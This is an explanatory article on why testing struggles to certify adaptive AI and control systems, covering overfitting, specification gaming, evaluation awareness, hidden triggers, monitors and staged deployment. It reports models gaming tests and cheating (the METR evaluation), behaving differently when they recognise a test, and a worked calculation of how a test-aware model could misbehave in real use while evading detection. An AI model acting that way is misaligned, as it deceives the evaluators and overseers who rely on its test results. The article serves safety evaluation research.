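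In other cases the size of the test matters. One is bio-creep, in which small losses add up over successive versions. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1 per cent in each generation adds up to about 40 per cent after 50. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 99 to 98 per cent between one version and the next, a tester needs about 2,300 requests per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At that rate, refusals would fall to about 90 per cent by the tenth version, and 160 requests would nearly always show the difference from the original.

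Regularly comparing an adaptive system with its original version does not help against a sudden change. The service agent that learned to give refunds would have passed checks up to round 50. A tester who suspected the cause could have staged an undeserved refund with a high rating in the first few rounds, much as Hudson and colleagues' search sets up a harmful history. Otherwise, the tester would have had to keep testing for as long as the agent kept learning.

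Testing the long-running model better requires longer runs, which means fewer of them in the same computing time. In 100 hours, a tester could do 600 runs of ten minutes, and if all of them passed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.5 per cent. But those runs would be too short to catch an escape that takes an hour. With 100 runs of an hour each, all passing, the bound would be 3 per cent. If the model works for a day at a time, the tester could do only four full-length runs, and the bound would be 53 per cent even if all four passed.

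## Can a system adapt to the tests themselves?

A system can also pass because it has adapted to the tests rather than to the work it will do in service. Developers, or the system's own learning process, may keep changing it until it passes a fixed set of tests. The system may find a shortcut that scores well without doing the task. Or it may recognise a test and behave differently than it would with real users.

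### Tuning a system to a fixed set of tests

Suppose that a traffic signal fails on 2 per cent of mornings. Developers test it on 300 recorded mornings, and it fails on six. They write a special rule for each of the six and replay the recordings, and the signal passes all 300. The 3/n bound would now put the failure probability below 1 per cent. On new mornings the signal still fails about 2 per cent of the time, because the six recorded mornings will not recur. The bound holds only if the developers draw the test runs after they have finished changing the signal.

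A system that adapts to the tests themselves is *overfitting*, which means fitting particular examples instead of the pattern behind them. Gabor and colleagues warned that any limited test suite may introduce unwanted biases into an adaptive system, which is one reason they proposed scenario coevolution.

Self-evolving agents can overfit without a developer's help. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied agents that load a reusable skill before each task. After each round of practice, a program rewrites the skill to make the agent pass the training tasks it just failed. They tested five such methods on six benchmarks, including spreadsheet editing and bug fixing, and compared them with a skill that a model wrote once and never changed. They froze each final skill before testing it on unseen tasks of the same kind.

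Of the 36 final skills, 21 beat an agent without a skill on the training tasks. Of these 21, 5 kept the whole gain on the new tasks, 13 kept part of it, and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 did worse on the new tasks than the agent without a skill.

In one example, a skill told the agent to create a summary file when a task required one, and an edit changed this to creating one for every task. The edit raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the score on new tasks by 5. Judged by training scores alone, it looked better than an earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks and raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the score on new tasks by 10.

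Programs that repair software show a milder form of the problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment on 449 tasks in which language models wrote patches, saw the results of automatically generated tests, and revised their patches. Another set of tests was hidden from the models.

| Model | Stage | Passed visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passed both |
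|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 179 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) | 187 |
| GPT-4o | before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 118 |
| GPT-4o | after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) | 127 |

For each model, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the visible tests, but only 8 or 9 more that also passed the hidden tests. Revision still helped, but less than half as much as the visible tests suggested. The review warns against concluding that every kind of test-guided revision makes repairs worse.

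*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports four runs in which the score on held-out data rose at every step. One agent went from 0.69 to 0.86 on 900 unseen programming problems. The paper treats the steady rise as a sign that the agents did not overfit, because an overfitted agent's held-out score should peak and then fall. That standard is lenient, because a system can improve on new tasks while its training scores overstate the improvement, as happened with the 13 skills that kept part of their gain.

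*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which an optimiser first improves an agent on one set of tasks and is then given a second set. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set, but they carried over weakly or not at all.

Replacing tests that the system has mastered may help. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote their own methods for proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The starting agent solved 12.7 per cent of 244 unseen problems. After 15 generations on a fixed set of tasks, the best agent solved 32.0 per cent. In a second run, new or harder tasks replaced mastered ones, and the best agent solved 45.1 per cent.

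This comparison rests on one run of each kind. The researchers also tested only two agents from the fixed run on the unseen problems but several from the other run, which gave the other run more chances of a high score. The comparison also does not isolate overfitting, since a fixed set of tasks may become too easy to show which agent is better.

### Earning the score by a shortcut

Hidden tests can expose overfitting, but they may not expose a shortcut, because it may score well on them too. In AI research, *specification gaming* means scoring well by doing something that the system's developers or users did not intend.

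Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that offer a shortcut. In one, a model must complete a list of written tasks, but one task file is empty. The model is told that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. It games the test if it invents an answer without mentioning that the task is missing. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

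All the leading models in the study took shortcuts at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Since the researchers designed every setting to make a shortcut attractive, the rates do not measure how often models take shortcuts in ordinary work.

To look for a cause, the researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model came from the first through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems such as mathematics and coding. This training raised the rate of shortcuts by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings, which resemble the training, and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the rise reflects greater skill, because some of the starting models could not get far enough in the harder settings to take the shortcut. Letting a model give up, or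 explicitly forbidding the shortcut, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

Shortcuts can also make a test result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

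METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
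| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A cheated attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as either a failure or a success requires an assumption. Leaving such attempts out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so a figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, comes from extending the trend far beyond them. Any undetected cheating counts as success in all three rows.

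METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Behaving differently in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench*, a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, by showing 12 language models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. For each model, they picked from a pool of 20 questions the five or fewer that best revealed its ability to tell the two apart.

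The result is an *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The real conversations came from public collections, so they may not resemble any particular company's traffic.

These scores show what the models can do when asked, but not whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The researchers also assume, without testing it, that the models answered honestly.

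Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The study compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. The run included no safety training, so a model can become more aware of tests as a side effect of learning other things.

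The same study trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to break rules in secret, and then tested them in 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Further experiments showed that o3 was less likely to act covertly when it reasoned that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from the models recognising tests rather than behaving better.

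If both rates cover the same samples, test awareness stated in the written reasoning can explain only part of the fall. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5 per cent of samples, which could account for at most 4.5 points of its 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 points out of 8.4. Unstated awareness could explain more.

Results from other studies differ on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, with the size and direction of the change varying by model. In another experiment it cites, adding or removing written remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

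*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

### How wrong a clean result can be

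Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much a tester can misjudge a system that behaves badly only in situations that are rare in the tests. The system responds exactly as a safe one would unless the input contains a *trigger*. A share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use contain the trigger. Each triggered input causes extra harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

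The trigger can arise without anyone planting it. In one of Srivastava's examples, a driverless car's test data contain very little snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region. A system that recognises tests also has a trigger, which is ordinary use.

The argument has four steps:

1. As in the 3/n calculation, m randomly chosen tests all miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. If they all miss it, the unsafe system produces the same results as a safe one. The tester therefore has to give both systems the same estimate of risk.
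3. The true risks of the two systems differ by at least δL. If the estimate is nearer to one system's risk, it is wrong by at least δL/2 for the other. When both systems are equally likely, this happens half the time, so the average error is at least δL/4.
4. Multiplying by the probability from the first step gives the bound:

average error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The average covers both systems, so the error must be at least this large for one of them. The bound would still hold if the right-hand side were twice as large, because any estimate between the two risks is wrong by δL/2 on average.

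Suppose the trigger occurs in one test in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) but in one use in ten (δ = 0.1), and causes the greatest possible harm (L = 1). After 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.023. More tests reduce it slowly at first:

| Tests | Chance that all miss the trigger | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.009 |
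| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.001 |

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n bound puts the failure probability below 0.3 per cent. The bound is correct for the mix of situations in the tests, where the unsafe system fails once in 10,000 runs, but in real use the system fails in 10 per cent of cases.

The argument also applies to adaptive systems if the whole history is treated as the input. If a failure takes longer to develop than any test lasts, ε is zero and more tests do not reduce the error, while δ grows as more systems in service run long enough to develop it.

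### Choosing the tests and looking inside the system

The figure of 0.023 applies only to testers who draw their tests at random from a fixed mix. A tester who suspects that snow causes trouble can simply drive in snow. For testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a different bound:

average error ≥ (εL/4) × (1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is about 0.00002, a thousandth of the other figure. To make clever choices useless, the proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every choice hits it with the same probability ε. But this also makes the trigger rare in real use, where its average share is ε too, which removes the large gap between testing and use that caused the large error.

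Another of Srivastava's theorems restores the gap by making the trigger depend on a secret key. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has the key, and a tester without it cannot find the trigger in any practical amount of time. The theorem relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it describes sabotage better than it describes a system that has learned something undesired from experience.

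Testers with access to the system's internals could also use a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a certain hidden state is on. Suppose a probe detects 90 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If it flags 18 per cent of the inputs in real use, the trigger's true share is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. In the tests, where the trigger is rare, the probe would flag almost exactly 10 per cent, nearly all of them false alarms. Comparing the two rates would therefore show that the trigger is more common in real use than in the tests.

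This calculation needs samples from real use, which the tester in the original argument did not have. Someone with such samples could often check the outcomes directly, since 30 uses would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one triggered input. The probe is most useful when the harm is hard to see in the output or appears only later.

Srivastava also gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the total risk with a probe, but this part of the paper is unreliable. Halfway through the proof, Srivastava rejects the first answer. The proof also depends on a correction for the probe's mistakes that fails in a simple case. With the numbers above, the corrected estimate is 0.56 when the true harm is 1 per triggered input.

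Experiments on real models offer better reasons to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users.

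### How realistic is a hidden trigger?

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, but a reader can check each of the four steps behind its bound for random tests. The bound depends on the assumption that the system is indistinguishable from a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. Srivastava calls this a worst case and does not claim that typical trained models have such triggers. The paper contains no measurements of ε or δ, and a tester usually knows neither, so the bound shows how large an error could go unnoticed but not how large the error is in any actual test.

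Measurements of evaluation awareness give a rough idea of whether a model could plausibly escape detection by misbehaving only when it believes it is in real use. A model that often mistakes tests for real use will misbehave in some of them. If it mistook one test in five, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 30 tests, and the testers would catch it if they could recognise the misbehaviour.

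The model could avoid this by misbehaving only when a test seemed very unlikely, but it would then miss most of its opportunities in real use. Suppose the model scores each input for how much it looks like a test, the scores follow bell curves of the same width in tests and in real use, and its AUROC is 0.89, the highest that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured. If it misbehaved in only one test in 10,000, it could misbehave in at most about 2.4 per cent of real uses. That is about a quarter of the 10 per cent in the worked example, and it lowers the bound after 1,000 tests from 0.023 to about 0.005. Better recognition would raise the bound again. In each of the three companies' model families that the researchers compared, the newest model was the best at telling tests from real use.

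## What can lower the risk that testing leaves?

A system that behaves well in tests and badly in use will pass any number of tests. Its makers can still reduce the harm by limiting what it may learn, checking each update, monitoring it in service and expanding its use gradually.

### Limiting what the system may change

The strictest limit on learning is to stop it before the system goes into service, as Kwesiga and colleagues did with their traffic signal controller. The 3/n bound then stays valid as long as the traffic resembles the tests. But the signal can no longer adjust if, for example, a distant bridge closes and changes its traffic in a way its training did not include.

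A looser limit lets the system learn but restricts the effect of what it learns. NASA tried this on an F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight. According to Larson, Burken and colleagues in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, the network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. A reference model calculated how an undamaged aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick, and a conventional program moved the control surfaces accordingly. The network learned to correct the errors that remained. NASA simulated damage in flight, for example by locking one of the two stabilators, the movable horizontal surfaces at the tail.

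The network ran on a single separate processor. According to Bosworth's project slides, *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, the limits ran on four redundant flight computers, with software of a higher safety class. NASA therefore only had to show that the limits would catch the network if it went wrong, not that it could never go wrong.

Some limits applied to the learning itself. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the neural network ignored errors below a threshold, so that it would not constantly adapt to small ones. Engineers set the threshold at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. They also capped the network's weights.

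Other limits applied to the network's commands. The engineers' main worry was a *hardover*, a faulty command that rapidly moves a control surface and holds it in its new position. The pilot required that switching the network off never change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g or the sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity).

The first safety monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional controls whenever its acceleration, altitude or another measured quantity left a set range. In a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor reacted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not react at all. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable and added a *floating limiter*, which watches the network's commands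 instead of the aircraft's response:

1. The limiter places a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window follows the command, but slowly.
3. If the command keeps going in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter holds it there and tells the network to stop learning.
4. If the command stays at the edge for longer than a set time, which was a tenth of a second for pitch, the limiter switches the network off and the conventional controls take over.

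With this limiter, the simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, which also included damage that made the aircraft less stable, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to 2.5 g. The load on the forward fuselage stayed below 80 per cent of the design limit, compared with more than 200 per cent without the limiter.

The engineers could test the limiter much more systematically than the network. They took a simulated manoeuvre and inserted a hardover at every half-second in turn, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They did not need to know what the network might have learned, because the limiter treats a runaway command the same way whatever caused it.

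The limiter was hard to tune. When the aircraft is undamaged, the network has little to correct and the window can be tight, but after damage the network must make large corrections immediately. For the three seconds after a stabilator failure, the engineers therefore let the pitch window move at least 50 times as fast as before. In a few simulations, the limiter still switched the network off moments after it started, typically during the most severe failures, when the aircraft most needed the network. According to Bosworth, the only safety disengagements in flight came from very aggressive pilot inputs.

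The flights also produced an undesired adaptation that the limits, which guard against runaway commands, could not prevent. With a stabilator locked, the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but it also made the aircraft prone to *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side. Bosworth attributes this to an interaction between the pilot, who was unconsciously compensating for the locked surface, and the network, which was learning to do the same. NASA redesigned the controller, and the new version performed significantly better in flight.

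How well such limits work therefore depends on how well the engineers describe the harm. A 90-second cap on the main road's green light would keep the learning traffic signal from holding that light green all morning, but the signal could still learn to give the side road only five seconds of green at a time.

A system can also keep what it learns but wait for evidence before using it. *LiSA* (2026) describes a safety filter for AI systems that turns reports of its mistakes into rules. For each broad rule, the filter counts the later cases that supported and contradicted it, then calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. It applies the rule only if this estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose that every accuracy seemed equally plausible beforehand, and that the cautious estimate is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95 per cent probability. If neither rule has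 been contradicted, one with three supporting cases gets an estimate of 47 per cent, and one with thirty gets 91 per cent.

The drawback is delay, because a rule about a rare danger may take a long time to reach its thirtieth case. But the decision is based on a count. Shao and colleagues instead gave their self-evolving agents written instructions that relied on the agents' own judgement, and these restored only part of the caution the agents had lost.

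Most self-adaptive systems consider only the expected benefit of a change before making it, and some also consider the cost, but risk has been "largely ignored" (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025, *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*). One exception is a program for dispatching ambulances, which monitors how often obstacles to its goals occur, works out how serious the consequences are, and switches to a countermeasure if necessary.

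### Testing each update and keeping the old version

Makers can let a copy of the system learn, test the copy, and install it only if it passes. The remaining risk depends on the rule for passing as well as the number of tests. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares two rules for approving successive versions of a program that learns to land. One approves a version if enough of its test landings succeed. The other is based on the probability that the version's true success rate meets the requirement, and it was much stricter about versions close to that requirement.

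In an invented example, the requirement is a 90 per cent success rate, and 19 of 20 test landings succeed. The first rule approves the version because 95 per cent of its landings succeeded. But if every success rate seemed equally plausible before the tests, the probability that the true rate is at least 90 per cent is only 64 per cent. With 190 successes in 200 landings, the same proportion, that probability is 99 per cent. The second rule therefore delays good updates until there have been enough tests to show that they are good.

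If a bad version passes testing, its developers can limit the damage by returning to an earlier one, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. For a system that keeps learning, the saved copy has to include everything that learning changes. Restoring an agent's old weights but not its old memory would leave in place the new memory that may have caused the problem.

Going back to an earlier version also discards desired adaptations. If the learning signal began to neglect the side road three weeks ago, the table from before that time does not reflect last week's bridge closure. Going back also does not undo actions the system has already taken, such as paying refunds or publishing files.

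### Testing while the system runs

Some makers also test the system in service, but the tests can go out of date as the system changes. In *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Fredericks and Cheng (2015) address this with Proteus, a program that changes its tests as conditions change. They tried it on a simulated network of servers that store copies of each other's data and rearrange their connections when links fail.

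A test might expect a server to have 100 gigabytes of storage. If part of the disk breaks and the network copes with what is left, the test fails although nothing needs fixing. Proteus therefore calculates how *relevant* each test still is:

relevance = 1 − |measured value − expected value| ÷ |expected value + margin|,

where the engineer chooses the margin. With a margin of 20 gigabytes, a measured capacity of 80 gives a relevance of 1 − 20 ÷ 120 = 0.83, and a capacity of 60 gives 0.67. The researchers counted a test as passed if its relevance was at least 0.75. Proteus then checks the result against a separate function that measures whether the network is meeting the goal to which the test belongs:

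| | Goal met | Goal violated |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | Proteus rests the test until the next round | The network reconfigures itself and Proteus adjusts the test |
| Test fails | Proteus adjusts the test | The network reconfigures itself |

Seven of the 36 tests checked safety and other conditions that must always hold. Proteus ran these in every round and never adjusted them.

Across 50 simulated runs, Proteus ran fewer tests than a fixed test plan and produced significantly fewer false alarms, meaning tests that failed although the goal was met (Fredericks and Cheng call these "false negatives"). It also had significantly fewer tests that passed although the goal was violated. But testing during operation lengthened the average simulation by two-thirds, from 13.8 seconds without any testing to 23.0 seconds with Proteus. The experiment shows that the tests remained suited to the system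 as it changed, but not that they made it safer, because the researchers did not measure how many faults the tests found.

Keeping tests in step with the system can even be harmful. Proteus assumes that the goal functions are right, so it changes any test that fails while the goal is met. Suppose the learning signal's goal is to get cars across the junction, and a test expects nobody on the side road to wait longer than five minutes. If the signal starts to make cars there wait longer, the test fails but the goal is met, so Proteus would raise the expected wait. The engineer can prevent this by marking the test as one that never changes, but must first recognise that the wait matters.

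The part of the program that adjusts the tests also has set tolerances, which limit how far it can adjust a test. Fredericks (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing*, varied the size of these adjustments in the server network and in a simulated robot vacuum cleaner. The size made no significant difference in either, so engineers may not need to tune it carefully.

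### Monitors that need no correct answer

A *run-time monitor* is a separate check that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes. It needs a way to recognise a wrong result even when nobody knows the right one. It can use a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links two results. For example, nobody may know the shortest route from A to B, but a route planner has made a mistake if its route from A through C to B is shorter than the one it gave as the shortest from A to B.

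In *Triggering Adaptation via Contextual Metamorphic Relations*, DeVries and Fredericks (2024) turn such rules into monitors. A monitor in service can't control the inputs, so it compares results from different times, and only in situations where the rule should hold.

In one example, a simulated toy drone hovers by shining infrared light downwards. It climbs if the light comes back and descends if not. The monitor's first rule is that the reflected light should weaken, or at least grow more slowly, while the drone climbs. The second is that some light should reappear soon while it descends. If the sensor is stuck on, a drone without the monitor flies away, but the monitor detects that climbing makes no difference to the light and lets the drone sink. If the sensor is dead, the monitor detects that no light reappears and adds thrust.

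With a dead sensor and a start from 5 metres, the reported top speed fell from 49.2 to 8.9 miles an hour. The 49.2 figure can't be right, because an object dropped from 5 metres reaches only about 22 miles an hour. Converting from metres per second to miles per hour twice would give about 49. That mistake would inflate both figures by the same factor, so the top speed may still have fallen to less than a fifth of its original value.

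The researchers did not measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, and they leave its ability to detect faults to future work. In one of their simulations, the monitor raised a useful alarm although nothing was broken. The drone started too high for its sensor to detect any reflected light, the monitor reacted, and the drone came down at 7.8 miles an hour instead of 47. In another example, a monitor watches an automatic door that never closes. The rule gives the same alarm whether the cause is a damaged sensor or a person standing in front of the door.

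An engineer could require the learning signal to keep the longest wait on the side road similar on any two mornings with similar traffic. One of the two mornings should always come from the time when the signal passed its tests, because a monitor that compared each morning with the one before would miss a gradual increase in the waits.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. The city with 500 signals has about 18 failures in 182,500 signal-days a year. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the other days will report nearly all 18, along with about 1,825 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, and staff may soon stop checking them. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to raise false alarms a hundred times less often.

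Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a monitor makes a driverless car brake and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car and everyone around it would have done if it had not braked, and the answer depends on the model they use.

### Expanding use in stages

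A company that starts with a few copies of a system exposes fewer people to an unknown failure and gathers evidence for deciding whether to deploy more. Robotaxi companies expand this way. Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to add other cities, including London (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

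Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how large each step can be. They use a *confidence horizon*, which is how long a system that has run without a mishap can keep running before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. They calculate this instead of a bound on the failure probability.

In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, let x be the chance that it would still have come through its operation so far without a mishap. For a further period k times as long, the chance of coming through both periods is x^(1+k). By Bayes' rule, the confidence in a further period without a mishap is

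(P + (1 − P) × x^(1+k)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x).

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. This is another use of conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to changed versions of a car. If P is 90 per cent and the next period is five times as long as the last, the lowest confidence is 94 per cent, when x is about 0.69.

Bishop and colleagues list the values of P that support different horizons. For a system that has run for 100 days without a mishap, and a required confidence of 95 per cent, they give these results:

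| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further days covered |
|---|---|
| 7% | 4 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 82% | 100 |
| 92% | 500 |
| 95% | 10,000 |

The last row shows that an assessor who wants to look far ahead has to be almost as confident before the 100 days of operation as after them, so those days add very little confidence. For short steps, the evidence from operation adds much more.

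A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster because more vehicles are exposed to the same possible fault. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet's total operation after t years is proportional to t². The horizon h then satisfies (t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², which gives h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t. With k = 5, a year without a mishap supports another 1.45 years, instead of the five it would support for a fleet of constant size. In one example, a company runs 5 vehicles for two years and then adds 10 a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If it adds only 3 a month in the first year of production, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months.

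The researchers do not expect anyone to be confident that a self-driving car for public roads has no dangerous fault. For a short trial, they instead assume 80 per cent confidence that the car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. If the company accepts a 10 per cent chance of a mishap at each step, k is 3. It could run one car for a month, three in the next month and nine in the third. After those 13 vehicle-months, it could keep the nine cars running for another 4.3 months. The approximation holds only for about the first 100 vehicle-months. People who share the road with these cars also bear the risk without having agreed to it.

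The calculation treats the failure probability as fixed, so it doesn't cover an adaptive system unless the assessor's initial belief also rules out the system learning something dangerous. It also counts a thousand vehicles for one month the same as one vehicle for a thousand months, which are very different for learning systems. A thousand learning signals running for a week produce 7,000 signal-days, but no signal has run for more than a week. If the signals begin to neglect the side road after three weeks, all of them will do so at about the same time. A city could instead keep a few signals several months ahead of the rest, so that problems that take time to develop would tend to appear first where few people are affected.

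### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators face a similar problem when a company changes a product they have already approved. In 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

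The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The company can then make the changes in the approved plan without a new application for each one. It has to state in advance how it will test an update, which makes it harder to choose a convenient pass criterion after seeing the result, but it can only plan for changes it foresees.

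The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to *high-risk* systems, which include AI safety components in the management of road traffic. Three of its articles bear directly on testing and adaptation:

- Article 9 requires providers to reduce the risks until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set beforehand.
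- Article 15 concerns systems that continue to learn in service. Providers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops.
- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

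These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act does not specify how small a risk must be to be acceptable, and neither set of rules requires a proof of safety. The maker of the learning signal could list changes to the signal's table as planned, with an upper limit on waiting times. An undesired adaptation within that limit, such as moving the congestion to the next junction, would still count as planned.

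### Is monitoring enough, or is proof necessary?

People who rely on limited testing and monitoring argue that no check before use can be fully trusted. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, note that even thorough and costly safety assessments may be wrong, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. OpenAI has said much the same about its own evaluations. On this view, makers learn most from careful use.

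Others argue that careful use comes too late when the first failure is irreversible, so they want a proof, or an inspection of what the system has learned, before it acts. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates that airliners need, and Srivastava showed how random tests can miss a hidden trigger. A monitor does not remove this difficulty. Bishop and colleagues favour staged deployment, but they point out that nobody can determine how well a monitor works separately from the vehicle it watches, so the two need as much testing together as the vehicle would need alone.

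Safety regulators ask for different kinds of evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators ask for evidence that the developers followed good practice, not for statistical evidence that the software is free of dangerous design faults. The British nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. Each nuclear safety system needs a less extreme level of reliability on its own, because several different layers of protection share the task.

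The strongest objection to demanding proof is that a proof covers only a model of the system and its surroundings, and that model may be wrong. Inspecting a neural network's internals is even less reliable, as the mixed results of *AuditBench* suggest. A regulator who required proof of everything a learning system might do would in practice be banning it.

The dispute depends largely on how quickly the harm develops and how quickly someone can stop it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days, but it could not take back the method that its long-running model had published. The F-15's limiter had a tenth of a second to act, so it could not wait for a human decision, and it needed conventional controls that could immediately take over flying the aircraft.

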